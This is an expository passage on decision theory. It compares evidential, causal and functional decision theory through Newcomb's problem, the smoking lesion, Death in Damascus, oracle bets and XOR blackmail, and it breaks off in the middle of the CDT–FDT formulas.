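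Defenders of CDT reply that the two groups did not have the same opportunities. For most people who took both boxes, the million was never there, and every one-boxer who found the million could have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. They therefore say that comparing the groups' average winnings is the same mistake as judging restrictions by the uncorrected outbreak records.

A good answer to this is that the officer could correct her records because she could see how severe each outbreak was, whereas the participant in Newcomb's problem has no information with which to make a correction. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026), one of the conditions of the problem is that nothing the participant knows about herself, including how her deliberations are going, may change her probability that the predictor is right, given her choice. Neal notes a similar claim by the philosopher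 Arif Ahmed, that the participant has no evidence that relevantly distinguishes her from everyone else who faces the problem. If so, the averages are her best estimate of what people like her receive.

The chooser in Newcomb's problem is deciding whether to take the extra $1,000, not estimating what people like her receive. A friend who could see into the opaque box would tell her to take both boxes, whatever the opaque one contained, and she knows this in advance. Defenders of evidential decision theory have to explain why she should ignore that advice.

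### The smoking lesion

The usual counterexample to EDT involves no predictor. Suppose smoking does not cause cancer, but a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a liking for smoking. Someone who enjoys smoking values it at 1 and cancer at −100. Twenty percent of smokers and 5 percent of everyone else get cancer, entirely because of the lesion. EDT seems to imply that she should not smoke, since her expected loss is 19 if she smokes and 5 if she abstains. But abstaining cannot remove the lesion. If her probability of cancer is 0.1, it is 0.1 whether or not she smokes, so by abstaining she only gives up the pleasure.

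In the smoking lesion problem, nearly everyone agrees that the agent should smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, report that some philosophers argue from this that taking one box in Newcomb's problem is irrational, just as abstaining from smoking is, because the agent can't change what is in the box any more than she can give herself the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the analogy. Their theory, FDT, distinguishes a predictor that has modeled the agent's reasoning from a lesion that is only correlated with her act.

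Defenders of EDT can also reject the analogy, by denying that EDT tells her to abstain. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them an urge to smoke. Someone who notices the urge already has the bad news. If people with the urge have a 20 percent chance of cancer whether or not they smoke, then for her smoking is no further evidence of cancer, and under EDT she should enjoy it. This is the *tickle defence*, named after an imaginary sensation that reveals the hidden cause. In symbols, with *T* for the tickle,

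P(*s* | *a*, *T*) = P(*s* | *T*).

A causal model of the problem supports part of this defence. Sjölander (2026) points out in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that if the lesion affects neither people's theory of choice nor their beliefs, it cannot influence anyone who decides purely by EDT or CDT. The correlation between smoking and cancer must then come from people who decide in some other way, and it is not obvious that someone who follows either theory should apply those people's statistics to herself.

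### Can she know what the predictor knows?

The philosopher Ellery Eells extended the tickle defence to Newcomb's problem. He argued that whatever the predictor detected must influence a rational agent's choice through her beliefs and desires, which she can identify by reflecting. Once she knows them, her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, gave a similar argument about the beliefs an agent has when she finishes deliberating.

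Brian Skyrms objected that she might never get that far. In his model, her probability *x* of taking both boxes rises while that option looks better to her and falls while it looks worse. The comparison depends on the gap between her probability of getting the million given that she takes one box and her probability of getting it given that she takes both. Taking one box looks better by 1,000,000 times the gap, minus 1,000, so the options look equal when the gap is 0.001. Skyrms assumed that the gap shrinks to nothing as she becomes certain of either choice.

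Suppose the gap is 3.2*x*(1 − *x*), which is 0.8 when she is undecided. One box then looks much better, so *x* falls to about 0.0003, where the gap is 0.001. If *x* fell any lower, taking both would look better and *x* would rise again. She stays almost certain that she will take one box, with what Skyrms called "nagging Eellsian doubts". She settles on taking both only if she starts out more than about 99.97 percent sure that she will.

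In Skyrms's model, the gap depends only on how sure she is of her choice, so she stops deliberating when the two options look equally good. Huttegger changes that one assumption and lets the gap keep closing as she learns about her own inclinations, even during a tie. She may lean toward one box at first, but once the gap falls below 0.001, taking both looks better, and she moves toward taking both until she is certain. Under his assumptions, this happens wherever she starts. It seems right that she should not stop deliberating just because of a tie while she still has something to learn.

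The argument is weakest in assuming that introspection can close the gap. With a 90 percent accurate predictor, the gap starts at 0.8 and has to fall to 0.001, so the agent must be able to account for all but about one part in 800 of the connection between her act and the prediction. She has no reason to expect this if she believes that the predictor has scanned her brain and knows more than she does about how she decides. Huttegger accepts this limit, and his result covers agents who act with what he calls integrity, meaning that only their beliefs, their desires and the theory they accept influence their choice. An agent who believes in hidden influences on her choice may still take one box under EDT.

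David Lewis, who defended CDT, had made much the same concession. He agreed that the tickle defence shows that a fully rational agent cannot face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes full self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational and may not know how strong their own desires are. Huttegger replies that theories should be compared in their best versions, and that CDT is also demanding to use, because people have to weigh every relevant causal hypothesis.

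Lewis is right that full self-knowledge removes Newcomb's problem, since under Neal's conditions the problem exists only if the chooser's act remains connected to the prediction despite everything she learns while deliberating. The tickle defence therefore shows when the problem disappears, but not what to do when it remains.

### A bet that loses money

CDT's critics have also looked for cases where its followers lose money by their own choice. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. A buyer may take one box or neither. A predictor has already put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take.

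Because the predictor expected the buyer to take at most one box, at least one of the two contains $3. The buyer's estimates of their contents must therefore add up to at least $3, so her estimate for at least one box is $1.50 or more. Her choice cannot change the contents, so under CDT she pays $1 for that box. But if the predictor is right three times in four about buyers who take a box, the box she takes contains $3 only a quarter of the time. It is worth 75 cents on average, so she loses an average of 25 cents by following CDT, whereas under EDT she would buy nothing.

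Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* describes a second version in which the loss is certain. The buyer can first pay 20 cents to avoid being offered the boxes. Paying looks worthwhile if she expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents on average. She ends up 20 cents poorer, though she could have kept her money by refusing to pay and then refusing to buy.

Thinking longer does not help her. As she leans toward one box, she suspects that the predictor foresaw it, so the other box looks better, and she may go back and forth. Even if she ends up evenly divided, each box still seems to hold at least $1.50 on average. She could avoid the loss by letting a coin that the predictor cannot foresee pick the box. She would then have at least an even chance of finding $3, and would gain 50 cents or more on average. The bet therefore works only against a buyer who cannot randomize in this way.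 Nozick ruled out the same strategy in Newcomb's problem by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who chooses at random.

The bet is a harder case for CDT than Newcomb's problem in one respect. A two-boxer can say that she made the best of a bad situation that the predictor created, but the buyer could have declined the bet and lost nothing.

### Which theory to teach

Sjölander complains that writers often call one decision theory better than another without saying what "better" means. He measures a theory by the average result if a policy-maker could make everyone follow it, perhaps through education. In the smoking lesion problem, a theory affects people's welfare only through what they do, so CDT does at least as well as EDT, provided that people's beliefs are correct.

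He also proposes a "personal" decision theory, under which each agent does what is best for her. If 60 percent of people would be better off smoking, everyone should smoke under CDT as he defines it, while only those 60 percent should under personal decision theory. This advantage comes from his defining CDT by population averages, whereas most causal decision theorists would let an agent use whatever she knows about herself. In Newcomb's problem, an agent should take both boxes under either theory.

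In Newcomb's problem, the decision theory people are taught may influence the prediction as well as their choice. Let Δ be the amount by which teaching everyone causal decision theory (CDT) instead of evidential decision theory (EDT) would raise the probability that the predictor expects them to take two boxes. With CDT, each person gains $1,000 but loses Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so teaching CDT is better only if Δ is below 0.001.

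If the predictor bases his prediction on age, sex and schooling before the lesson, Δ is zero and CDT earns more. If he can detect signs of how people reason from their eye movements or brain activity, even a small effect of the lesson on his prediction reverses the result. For example, if the lesson raises the probability of a two-box prediction from 0.40 to 0.41, it costs $10,000 on average and gains $1,000.

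A causal decision theorist can accept all of this. The policy-maker acts before the prediction, so his choice of lesson causes it, and under CDT he should teach EDT when Δ is large. Because the measure ranks theories by the effects of instilling them, it does not settle what a participant should do once the boxes are full.

### Predictors who could exist

Neal argues that a moderately accurate predictor could exist today, though philosophers have often dismissed the problem as science fiction. Such a predictor could sort people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and predict that each person will do what most people in their category have done before.

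Neal starts with other writers' story of a philosophy student and an oracle called Cassandra, who asks her only whether she studies philosophy. The student knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty, and both theories tell her to take both. To make this a real Newcomb problem, Neal supposes that the student has just arrived from a career in military intelligence and hasn't heard what her classmates think. Her choice is now evidence of what philosophy students do, unless she thinks her background makes her atypical.

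In realistic cases of this kind, Neal thinks she should clearly take both boxes. Her choice has no effect on what earlier students did. The evidence for taking one box also depends on her not knowing her classmates' habits. If she learned them, she would take both boxes under EDT too, whatever they were.

He reaches the opposite conclusion about nearly perfect predictors, who he believes would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view, which identifies a mind by what it does rather than what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious and could not tell that it was a simulation. Suppose the participant thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real participant, and wants the real one to get the money. Taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million if she is the simulation, and costs $1,000 if she is real. Even CDT then recommends taking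 one box, because the expected gain is $500,000 and the expected loss is $500.

Neal and Sjölander thus agree about the extremes. The deciding factor is whether the prediction responds to the agent's own reasoning or only to facts about people like her. The old disagreement remains for cases in between, such as a brain scan that picks up some of her reasoning without simulating it.

### People who thought an AI had predicted them

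Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 percent of the time. Neal doubts this, and a recent experiment supports him. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,305 participants. In the first two, box A held a guaranteed $1 and box B held $3 or nothing. Some participants read that an AI system had predicted their choice and filled box B accordingly, but they did not learn how accurate it was. Others read that a random device had filled box B.

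The third study used imaginary situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, based on a prediction of whether you will attend interviews elsewhere. You must decide whether to accept another interview.

| Study | Condition | Gave up the sure gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (200 people) | AI | 41.0% |
| | Random wheel | 26.0% |
| 2 (601 people) | AI | 45.0% |
| | AI, after a chat with it | 42.0% |
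| | Random generator, with or without trial draws | 15.3% |
| 3 (303 people) | AI | 26.7% |
| | Human expert | 36.6% |
| | No prediction | 10.6% |

Across the first two studies, mentioning an AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by about 3.4. Assignment to conditions was random, so mentioning the AI very probably caused the difference. But between 15 and 26 percent of people gave up the dollar even when a random device had filled the box, although neither theory recommends doing so in that case. Some people in the AI groups may therefore also have given it up out of confusion.

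Naito and Shirado do not call the choice irrational, because it can be rational under EDT. With these prizes, however, EDT recommends one box only if the predictor's accuracy is above two thirds. In the second study, participants in the AI groups put it at 62 to 63 percent on average. At 62 percent, one box is worth $1.86 and both are worth $2.14, so both theories recommend taking both. Some participants must have believed in a higher accuracy, but those who took one box did not differ significantly in this belief from those who took both. (The question asked only how often the AI would match the choice they had made, so it is an imperfect measure of what EDT requires.)

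Naito and Shirado suggest that an AI prediction makes people treat the act they expect to choose as linked to the act they actually choose. Their statistical model fits this account best, but it gives only an 83 percent probability that the link was stronger with the AI than with the random device.

The experiment cannot show which choice is right. The best argument for taking one box depends on one-boxers ending up richer than two-boxers, and here they did not, because the AI made no real predictions. In the first study the program always "predicted" one box, so everyone who took box B alone received $3 and could have received $4 by taking both boxes.

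In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. The AI always predicted one box for half of them and two boxes for the rest. In the second group, the share who took one box fell over the rounds to 30.6 percent, still twice the share with a random generator. Across both groups, the accuracy of the predictions rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent, although the program never changed. Naito and Shirado interpret this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that people in the second group kept finding box B empty and learned to take the dollar.

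## Learning the prediction before choosing

In Newcomb's problem, the participant chooses without knowing what the predictor guessed. If she hears the guess or works it out before choosing, she can take it into account and may make it false.

### The contrary machine

Suppose a box has a red light and a green light. Someone types in a prediction of which light will flash next, and the box flashes the other one. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, calls this a counterpredictive device. It takes only a few lines of code to build, and no prediction typed into it will be correct, just as no single forecast is correct for the officer who restricts when the forecast is above 0.5. But its behavior is simple, and an observer who sees somebody else type "green" can be sure that the red light will flash.

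More information would not help the person typing. In 1814 the mathematician Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position and motion of every particle and could calculate the whole future. Ismael asks what would happen if this intelligence had to type its prediction into the box. To work out which light will flash, it must know what it will type, which is the prediction it is trying to make. If it arrives at green, the answer becomes red, and vice versa. The difficulty disappears if it keeps its prediction to itself and lets somebody else type.

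Ismael argues that such a box could exist even though the puzzle seems to rule it out in a deterministic universe, where the laws and the complete state at one time fix everything that follows. A list of past events fixes what the box will do only if one adds that nothing else exists that could interfere, and nobody inside the universe can know that.

People can falsify predictions about themselves without being spiteful. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow describes someone who can take either $1 or $100 and is told by an oracle who has seen the future that she will take the $1. Gallow says she should take the $100, because the prophecy changes neither what she wants nor what each choice would give her. As she comes to intend to take the $100, she should become more confident that the oracle was wrong or that she has misremembered the prophecy. An oracle who is never wrong therefore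 could not tell a sensible person this, just as Laplace's intelligence could not type a correct prediction into the box.

### Death in Damascus

A traveler must go to Aleppo or Damascus. Death has predicted which city she will choose and is already waiting there. His predictions are almost never wrong. Nobody tells her the prediction, but she can work it out once she knows which city she will choose. Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced this problem into decision theory in 1978.

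Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let *q* be her probability of going to Aleppo. Because Death's prediction is almost certainly right, *q* is also her probability that he is in Aleppo. Nothing she does now will move him, so under CDT the expected values are:

- Aleppo: 1 − *q*
- Damascus: *q*

Whether she leans toward Aleppo or Damascus, the other city looks better, because choosing either one is evidence that the other would have saved her. Under EDT the two cities are equally bad, because she expects to die in whichever one she chooses.

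Gallow thinks EDT's conclusion that the choice makes no difference confuses having no control over what to believe with having no control over what happens. The traveler will expect to die whatever she decides, but a friend who knew where Death was would see that one road leads to him and the other leads away.

Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, defines the property that both of her options lack. An act is *ratifiable* if it has the highest expected utility under CDT on the supposition that the agent has irrevocably chosen it. In symbols, *A* is ratifiable if

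*U*(*A* ‖ *A*) ≥ *U*(*B* ‖ *A*) for every alternative *B*,

where *U*(· ‖ *A*) stands for the utilities she expects to assign once she has decided on *A*. Neither city passes, since after deciding on either one she gives it a value of about 0 and the other a value of about 1.

A ratifiable act is a kind of fixed point. CDT can be treated as a rule that takes the traveler's probability of going to Aleppo and returns a recommendation. Below one half it recommends Aleppo, which would make the probability 1, and above one half it recommends Damascus, which would make it 0. If the traveler is certain of going to either city, CDT recommends the other, just as a forecast of 0.8 or 0.2 led the threshold officer to produce the opposite result.

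Other problems have one ratifiable act or several. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is ratifiable and taking one is not, because someone who has decided to take one box expects to find the million in it and sees that she would get $1,000 more by taking both. Gallow also describes a fairy godmother who leaves cake in whichever city she predicted the traveler would visit. Going to either city is ratifiable, so the traveler is in the same position as the forecaster who could have made any of several correct forecasts about the bank.

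### Choosing what one will regret

Someone who knowingly takes an unratifiable act knows she will wish she had done something else. Arntzenius (2007) holds in *No Regrets* that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. He uses this principle first against EDT, because someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem knows she would prefer both boxes once she saw the contents.

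CDT avoids that kind of regret in Newcomb's problem but not in Damascus. Arntzenius accepts that this instability is a problem for CDT. Joyce distinguishes two versions of the principle. The strong version forbids every choice the agent knows she will regret, so it forbids the traveler from going to either city. The weak version forbids such a choice only if she has an alternative she would not regret, so it allows either city.

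Letting her randomize is one way to give her such an alternative. If she tosses a coin that Death cannot foresee, he can only guess, and she survives half the time. Once she has decided to toss it, the two cities look equally good to her, so she has no reason to change her mind. At *q* = 0.5, CDT permits any mixture of the two, including an even one, so the rule that previously jumped past 0.5 now has a fixed point there.

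Arntzenius extended this idea to decisions in which the agent settles on probabilities for her acts without using an external device. In an example from Plommer's *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (2015), a game show host has put $100 in whichever of two boxes he predicted the contestant would not open, and she gets an extra $10 if she opens box A. She is indifferent between the boxes when she thinks there is a 45 percent chance that the $100 is in A. If her chance of opening A is 55 percent and the host's placement of the money reflects only that chance, each box is worth $55 to her.

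Plommer objects that this kind of calculation often averages the wrong numbers. Suppose you are about to adopt two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are either both cats or both dogs. An even-odds bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is one that he is a dog. But if you bet that Tim is a dog when Tom turns out to be a cat, and that Tim is a cat when Tom turns out to be a dog, you are certain to lose. The contestant has a similar problem if the host can foresee which box she will finally open, and not only her chances of opening each. She then gets $10 when she opens A and nothing when she opens B, so her mixed decision is worth $5.50 instead of $55. Randomizing helps only to the extent that the predictor cannot foresee the result.

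### The murder lesion

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan described cases in which even an unpredictable coin does not help. In one of them, which Joyce works through with numbers, you have a gun aimed at King Alfred. If you kill him, his brother will begin a golden age, worth 10. If you shoot and miss, Alfred will have you tortured, worth −10. If you do nothing, things stay as they are, worth 0. Thirty percent of people like you have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble, so they always miss. The lesion also gives many of them the nerve to kill, and 70 percent shoot. Only 10 percent of people without the lesion shoot, but they never miss.

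Before you decide, your chance of having the lesion is 0.3, so under CDT shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But among 100 people like you, 21 have the lesion and shoot, while 7 shoot without it. If you decide to shoot, your chance of having the lesion is therefore 0.75, and shooting is worth −5. If you decide not to shoot, your chance of having it falls to 0.125, and shooting would have been worth 7.5, so neither act is ratifiable.

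Tossing a coin to decide does not help, because the toss is not evidence about whether you have the lesion. Your chance of having it stays at 0.3. Shooting is still worth 4 and the toss is worth only 2, so once you had decided to toss, you would want to shoot instead.

Egan concluded that CDT recommends shooting and that you should refrain. EDT recommends refraining, since it values shooting at −5 and refraining at 0. Joyce rejects both of Egan's claims. In his view, CDT is a way to *evaluate* acts at each moment, but an agent should act on the evaluation only if she has used all the available evidence about what her acts would cause and can believe that she will do what the evaluation favors. The initial value of 4 meets neither condition. It leaves out your current preference for shooting, which is evidence of the lesion, and it holds only while you think you probably won't shoot.

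So you have to keep deliberating, which Joyce describes with Skyrms's model. Shooting looks better at first, so you lean toward it. That raises your probability of having the lesion, which makes shooting look worse. The process stops when this probability reaches 0.5 and both acts are worth 0.

How likely you are to shoot at that point depends on what you learn from your own inclinations. If you keep the chance of the lesion given each act at its original value, you stop with a 60 percent chance of shooting. This treats your inclination as evidence that you are bolder than most people, with or without a lesion. If you instead keep the chance of each act given the lesion at its original value, you stop at 40 percent. This assumes that you are like most people, and that without the lesion your chance of shooting is still only 10 percent. Joyce prefers the second method but admits he has no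 principled argument against the first.

Joyce says that at equilibrium you may rationally do either. Plommer tentatively accepts a later version of this proposal. The proposal explains why you should not act on the initial figure of 4, but it does not remove the regret. If you break the tie by shooting, you gain new evidence that you are the kind of person who shoots. With the first method, your chance of having the lesion is again 0.75, and you expect to lose 5. Joyce can say that you did not judge shooting to be better when you made the final pick, but anyone who shares Egan's sense that shooting is reckless will still want to know why a tie makes it acceptable.

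### An oracle at the ballgame

An agent can also learn something about the result of her choice without learning what she will choose. According to the online essay *Why ain'cha rich?*, Arntzenius devised this case to show followers of CDT doing better than followers of EDT. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90 percent of their games, and you must bet on one team.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
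| Bet on Yankees | 1 | −2 |
| Bet on Red Sox | −1 | 2 |

A bet on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on average, and a bet on the Red Sox is worth −0.7. Before you bet, an oracle who is never wrong tells you whether you will win your bet. If she says you will win, the Yankees bet appears to pay 1 and the Red Sox bet 2. If she says you will lose, the Yankees bet appears to cost 2 and the Red Sox bet 1. The Red Sox look better after either message, so under EDT you always bet on them, and you lose 0.7 per game on average.

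Without the oracle, you would have followed EDT and bet on the Yankees. If you know how you will respond to her messages, you should be willing to pay up to 1.40 per game not to hear them, although they are free and always true. Arntzenius found the same foreseeable reversal in Newcomb's problem.

The mistake is easiest to see in the 90 percent of games that the Yankees win. The oracle tells you that you will lose, so you choose the Red Sox to keep the loss small. But you lose *because* you chose the Red Sox, and a bet on the Yankees would have won. The oracle's prediction took into account both the game and the bet you would make, but you treated it as if it would hold for either bet.

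Leong argues in *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds* that the oracle's prediction is guaranteed to hold only for the bet you actually make. To tell you truthfully that you will win, she needs to know that the Yankees will win and that you will bet on them when you hear her prediction, but not whether a bet on the Red Sox would have won. If you would have responded by betting on the Red Sox, she would not have told you that you would win.

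What she can truthfully say therefore depends on how you would respond:

| How you would respond | True message if Yankees win | True message if Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Yankees after either message | "win" | "lose" |
| Red Sox after either message | "lose" | "win" |
| Yankees after "win", Red Sox after "lose" | either | none |
| Red Sox after "win", Yankees after "lose" | none | either |

In two of the eight cases the predictor has to stay silent because you, like the contrary box, would falsify anything she told you. In two others, either message would come true. Whether it is worth becoming a person who responds in a particular way is a separate question about policies.

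One commenter on Leong's essay objected that the agent normally doesn't know where the guarantee stops. If she knew the message could be false for some bet, she could make that bet and prove the oracle wrong. If she doesn't know, it is unclear how she could use the message. The commenter suggested she assume the message is true whichever bet she considers, just as people who deliberate assume they could make either choice although they will make only one. Another commenter pointed out that the Red Sox would be the right choice if the oracle were a fixer who had promised to arrange the game so that her bet wins.

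The first suggestion overlooks the difference between the fixer and the oracle. The fixer's promise holds whatever you do, because your bet causes him to change the result. The oracle cannot change the result, so you learn nothing from her message about the bet you don't make. An agent who assumes otherwise treats the oracle like a fixer and loses 0.7 per game.

Leong is right about the oracle, but he goes too far in concluding that the case damages CDT as well as EDT. He says both theories assume the prediction holds for every act, but a causal decision theorist can hold the game fixed instead of the message.

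### What to hold fixed

Gallow takes this position on foreknowledge, by which he means knowledge of future events that was caused by those events, such as knowledge from a time traveler's report. He thinks foreknowledge raises no new problems for CDT, provided that the theory holds fixed whatever does not depend causally on the agent's choice.

Suppose you can bet $50 on the toss of a fair coin, and heads would bring you $150. An oracle tells you that the coin will land tails. Some versions of CDT still recommend betting, because the chance of heads given that you bet is one half, which makes the bet worth $25 on average. Gallow replies that the toss does not depend on your bet. If the coin is going to land tails, it would land tails whether or not you bet, so betting would lose you $50.

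In the baseball case, your bet does not affect who wins, so the same rule holds the winner fixed. You don't know the winner, but the oracle's message connects it with your choice. Let *q* now be your probability of betting on the Yankees. If the oracle has told you that you will win, *q* is also your probability that the Yankees will win. Under CDT, the Yankees bet is then worth 3*q* − 2 and the Red Sox bet 2 − 3*q*, so the Yankees bet is better if *q* is above two thirds. Both bets are ratifiable, because if you are sure you will bet on a team, you are sure it will win. If she has told you that you will lose, the Yankees bet is better only if *q* is below one third, and neither bet is ratifiable, which puts you in the traveler's position.

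So CDT does not simply recommend the Yankees. Suppose you start out equally likely to bet either way, whatever you hear. Being told that you will win makes it 90 percent likely that you will bet on the Yankees, since most winning bets are on the Yankees, and being told that you will lose makes it 10 percent likely. The Yankees initially look better after either message. But after "lose", they look worse the more you lean toward them, and your deliberation stops when you are one third likely to bet on them.

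Gallow discusses two cases in which the agent's choice influences the event the oracle foretells. In the first, a pauper must go into battle tomorrow. He has a 90 percent chance of surviving if he spends his savings on armor and a 10 percent chance if he doesn't. An oracle tells him that he will survive. It seems to follow that he should keep his money, which is the Idle Argument with the armorer in place of the doctor. Gallow values survival at 10 and the savings at 1. If the pauper buys the armor, it very probably saves his life, and if he doesn't, he survives anyway and keeps his savings. Each choice therefore looks right to someone who is going to make it. CDT favors buying the armor if his probability of buying it is above one fifth, and otherwise keeping the money.

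In the second case, you must toss either a black coin, which lands heads two times in three, or a white one, which lands tails two times in three. You win $90 if the black coin lands heads and lose $90 if it lands tails. Nothing is at stake on the white coin. The oracle says that the coin you toss will land tails. Most people would choose the white coin to avoid a certain loss, but then her message was about the white coin, and they have turned down a bet worth $30 on average. If you choose the black coin, you lose $90. Whichever coin you expect to toss, the other looks better, and CDT favors the black coin only while your probability of choosing it is below one quarter.

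Gallow finds it unsatisfactory that advice changes with the agent's opinion of what she will do, and he has proposed revisions of CDT to prevent it. He claims that the problem already arises in Damascus, where nobody has seen the future. These examples support him, and they also support CDT's comparison of the options in each case, which matches what a well-informed friend would say about the option not taken.

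Other philosophers hold the message fixed. Suppose Santa has left a toy for either you or your sister and coal for the other, and you have a sticker to put on one of the two presents. An oracle says that the present with the sticker will contain the toy. On a theory that Christopher Hitchcock proposed in 2016, you should put the sticker on your own present if you want the toy. Gallow objects that if you could see into the presents and watched your sister pay $90 to put the sticker on hers, you would think she was wasting her money, because the sticker cannot change what is inside. But people who follow Hitchcock's advice always get the toy, so a defender of EDT will find this objection no more persuasive here than in Newcomb's problem.

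### Can she predict her own choice?

All these calculations give the agent a probability for the act she is deciding about. Some philosophers deny that she can have one. Isaac Levi, developing an argument of Wolfgang Spohn's, wrote that "deliberation crowds out prediction". White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, illustrates the argument with the choice of whether to get out of bed. Suppose you judge that you will probably stay there. This can't be a reason for staying, since you can overturn the prediction by getting up. It can't be a reason for getting up either, because once you decided to get up on that basis, you would no longer be likely to stay.

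White accepts this much but thinks it proves little about self-prediction in general, because it applies only to the decision a person is making now. If you know that you always say something cruel to your mother on the telephone, you may have good reason not to call her. Likewise, a health officer choosing between restricting now and waiting until cases rise should ask whether she will in fact restrict then. But White adds that someone who expects to betray a friend's secret eventually may not use that as an excuse to betray it today for a laugh, although he might reveal it now if that would do less damage than letting it slip later.

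Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, rejects Levi's stronger claim, that a person who is deliberating has no forecast of her decision. In one example, a close friend whose judgment you trust completely tells you that you will decide to adopt a child. You are certain of what you will decide, but you have not decided, because you do not yet see the reasons as your friend expects you to. As you come to see them, your confidence in the prediction grows. Hieronymi explains that an outcome can be certain and still depend on your decision. Some uncertain outcomes do not depend on your decision, such as a genetic disease that has a 30 percent chance of developing whatever you do. Making a decision about an outcome is pointless only when the outcome does not depend on you.

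Her examples work because the prediction and the reasons agree. Ismael similarly explains why they can agree by treating a decision as a self-fulfilling prediction, unlike the self-defeating prediction that the contrary box receives. Whatever you decide, it will be true that you decided it, so evidence about what you will decide does not limit what you can decide. The decision then gives you new evidence about everything that depends on it.

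Levi's claim is hardest to maintain in Death in Damascus. The more likely the traveler thinks she is to go to Aleppo, the more reason she has not to go, because Death is more likely to be there. White's point about getting out of bed still applies, since this reason weakens as she acts on it, so her probability of going drifts toward one half. But she can't avoid the instability by refusing to predict herself. If she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Death is in Aleppo, and she trusts his predictions, she is committed to a 70 percent chance that she will go there. To avoid forecasting her own act, she would need to have no opinion about where Death is, and then she could not use CDT to choose between the cities.

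## Choosing in advance how to respond to predictions

The oracle at the ballgame could truthfully send only messages that were consistent with how the bettor would respond. Someone who knows this can choose, before hearing any message, a rule that assigns an act to each message she might receive. Decision theorists call such a rule a *policy*.

Usually it makes no difference whether she chooses the rule early or the act late. Let *m*(*s*, *r*) be the message that a person with rule *r* receives in state *s*, and *L*(*s*, *a*) her loss from act *a* in that state. The average loss of the rule, summed over all the states, is

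Σ P(*s*) × *L*(*s*, *r*(*m*(*s*, *r*))).

Suppose someone adopts a rule in advance for how to respond to each prediction. If the prediction depends only on the state of the world, as a weather forecast does, she can group the states by the prediction she would receive in them and find the best act for each prediction separately. She would choose the same acts after reading the prediction. But if the prediction also depends on her rule, changing how she would respond to a prediction can change the states in which she receives it. The best rule may then include an act that looks wrong once the prediction has arrived.

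### A letter about termites

A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who is never wrong finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 if he sent her a letter asking for it. He sends the letter only if either the house has termites or she would pay, but not both. The letter explains all this. Decision theorists call the problem XOR Blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or".

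Suppose the chance of termites is 1 percent.

| Her rule | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

The rule of paying costs $990 more on average and doesn't prevent termites. EDT still recommends paying once she has read the letter, because she then knows that exactly one of the two statements is true. If she pays, the house is sound and she loses $1,000, but if she refuses, it has termites and she loses $1,000,000.

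The tickle defence does not help EDT here. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Functional Decision Theory* that an EDT agent would pay even if she knew herself perfectly. Her act is evidence about the termites because of what the letter says, and examining her own desires can't remove that evidence.

Defenders of EDT can reply that among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. The same kind of comparison favored people who take one box in Newcomb's problem, but here the result depends on counting only the recipients. That excludes homeowners who would pay but have termites, because they never get a letter. Among all homeowners, those who would refuse do better.

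The meaning of "no action" has also changed. Once she has the letter, doing nothing means refusing to pay, which under EDT seems to cost $1,000,000. When she chooses a rule, doing nothing means never responding to such letters, which costs $10,000 on average. This figure is lower because it includes the 99 percent of cases in which her house is sound and the predictor, knowing she would refuse, sends no letter.

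Even under EDT, she would choose to refuse if she could decide before any letter came, because her choice of rule gives no evidence about whether she has termites. If she couldn't commit in advance, she should be willing to pay up to $990 for the predictor to leave her alone, just as the bettor should have paid not to hear the oracle.

Responding can cost much more. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe an AI system that trades shares and faces a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The letter's sender demands $100 million. A rule of paying costs $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for a rule of refusing.

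### Two reasons to refuse

CDT recommends refusing even after the letter has arrived. If the homeowner's probability of termites is *q*, refusing has an expected loss of $1,000,000*q*, and paying adds $1,000 to it. Functional decision theory (FDT) also recommends refusing, but it compares different hypothetical situations.

Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a procedure that other people or machines may also run or predict. Two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum, even if neither influences the other. Imagining that the sum had a different answer means imagining a change on both displays. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relationship *subjunctive dependence*. It includes causal dependence but excludes coincidences, such as two calculators both being pink.

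After an observation *x*, CDT and FDT each recommend the act *a* with the highest expected value *V*, but they calculate it differently:

- CDT: E(*V* | do(act = *a*), observation = *x*)
- FDT: E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

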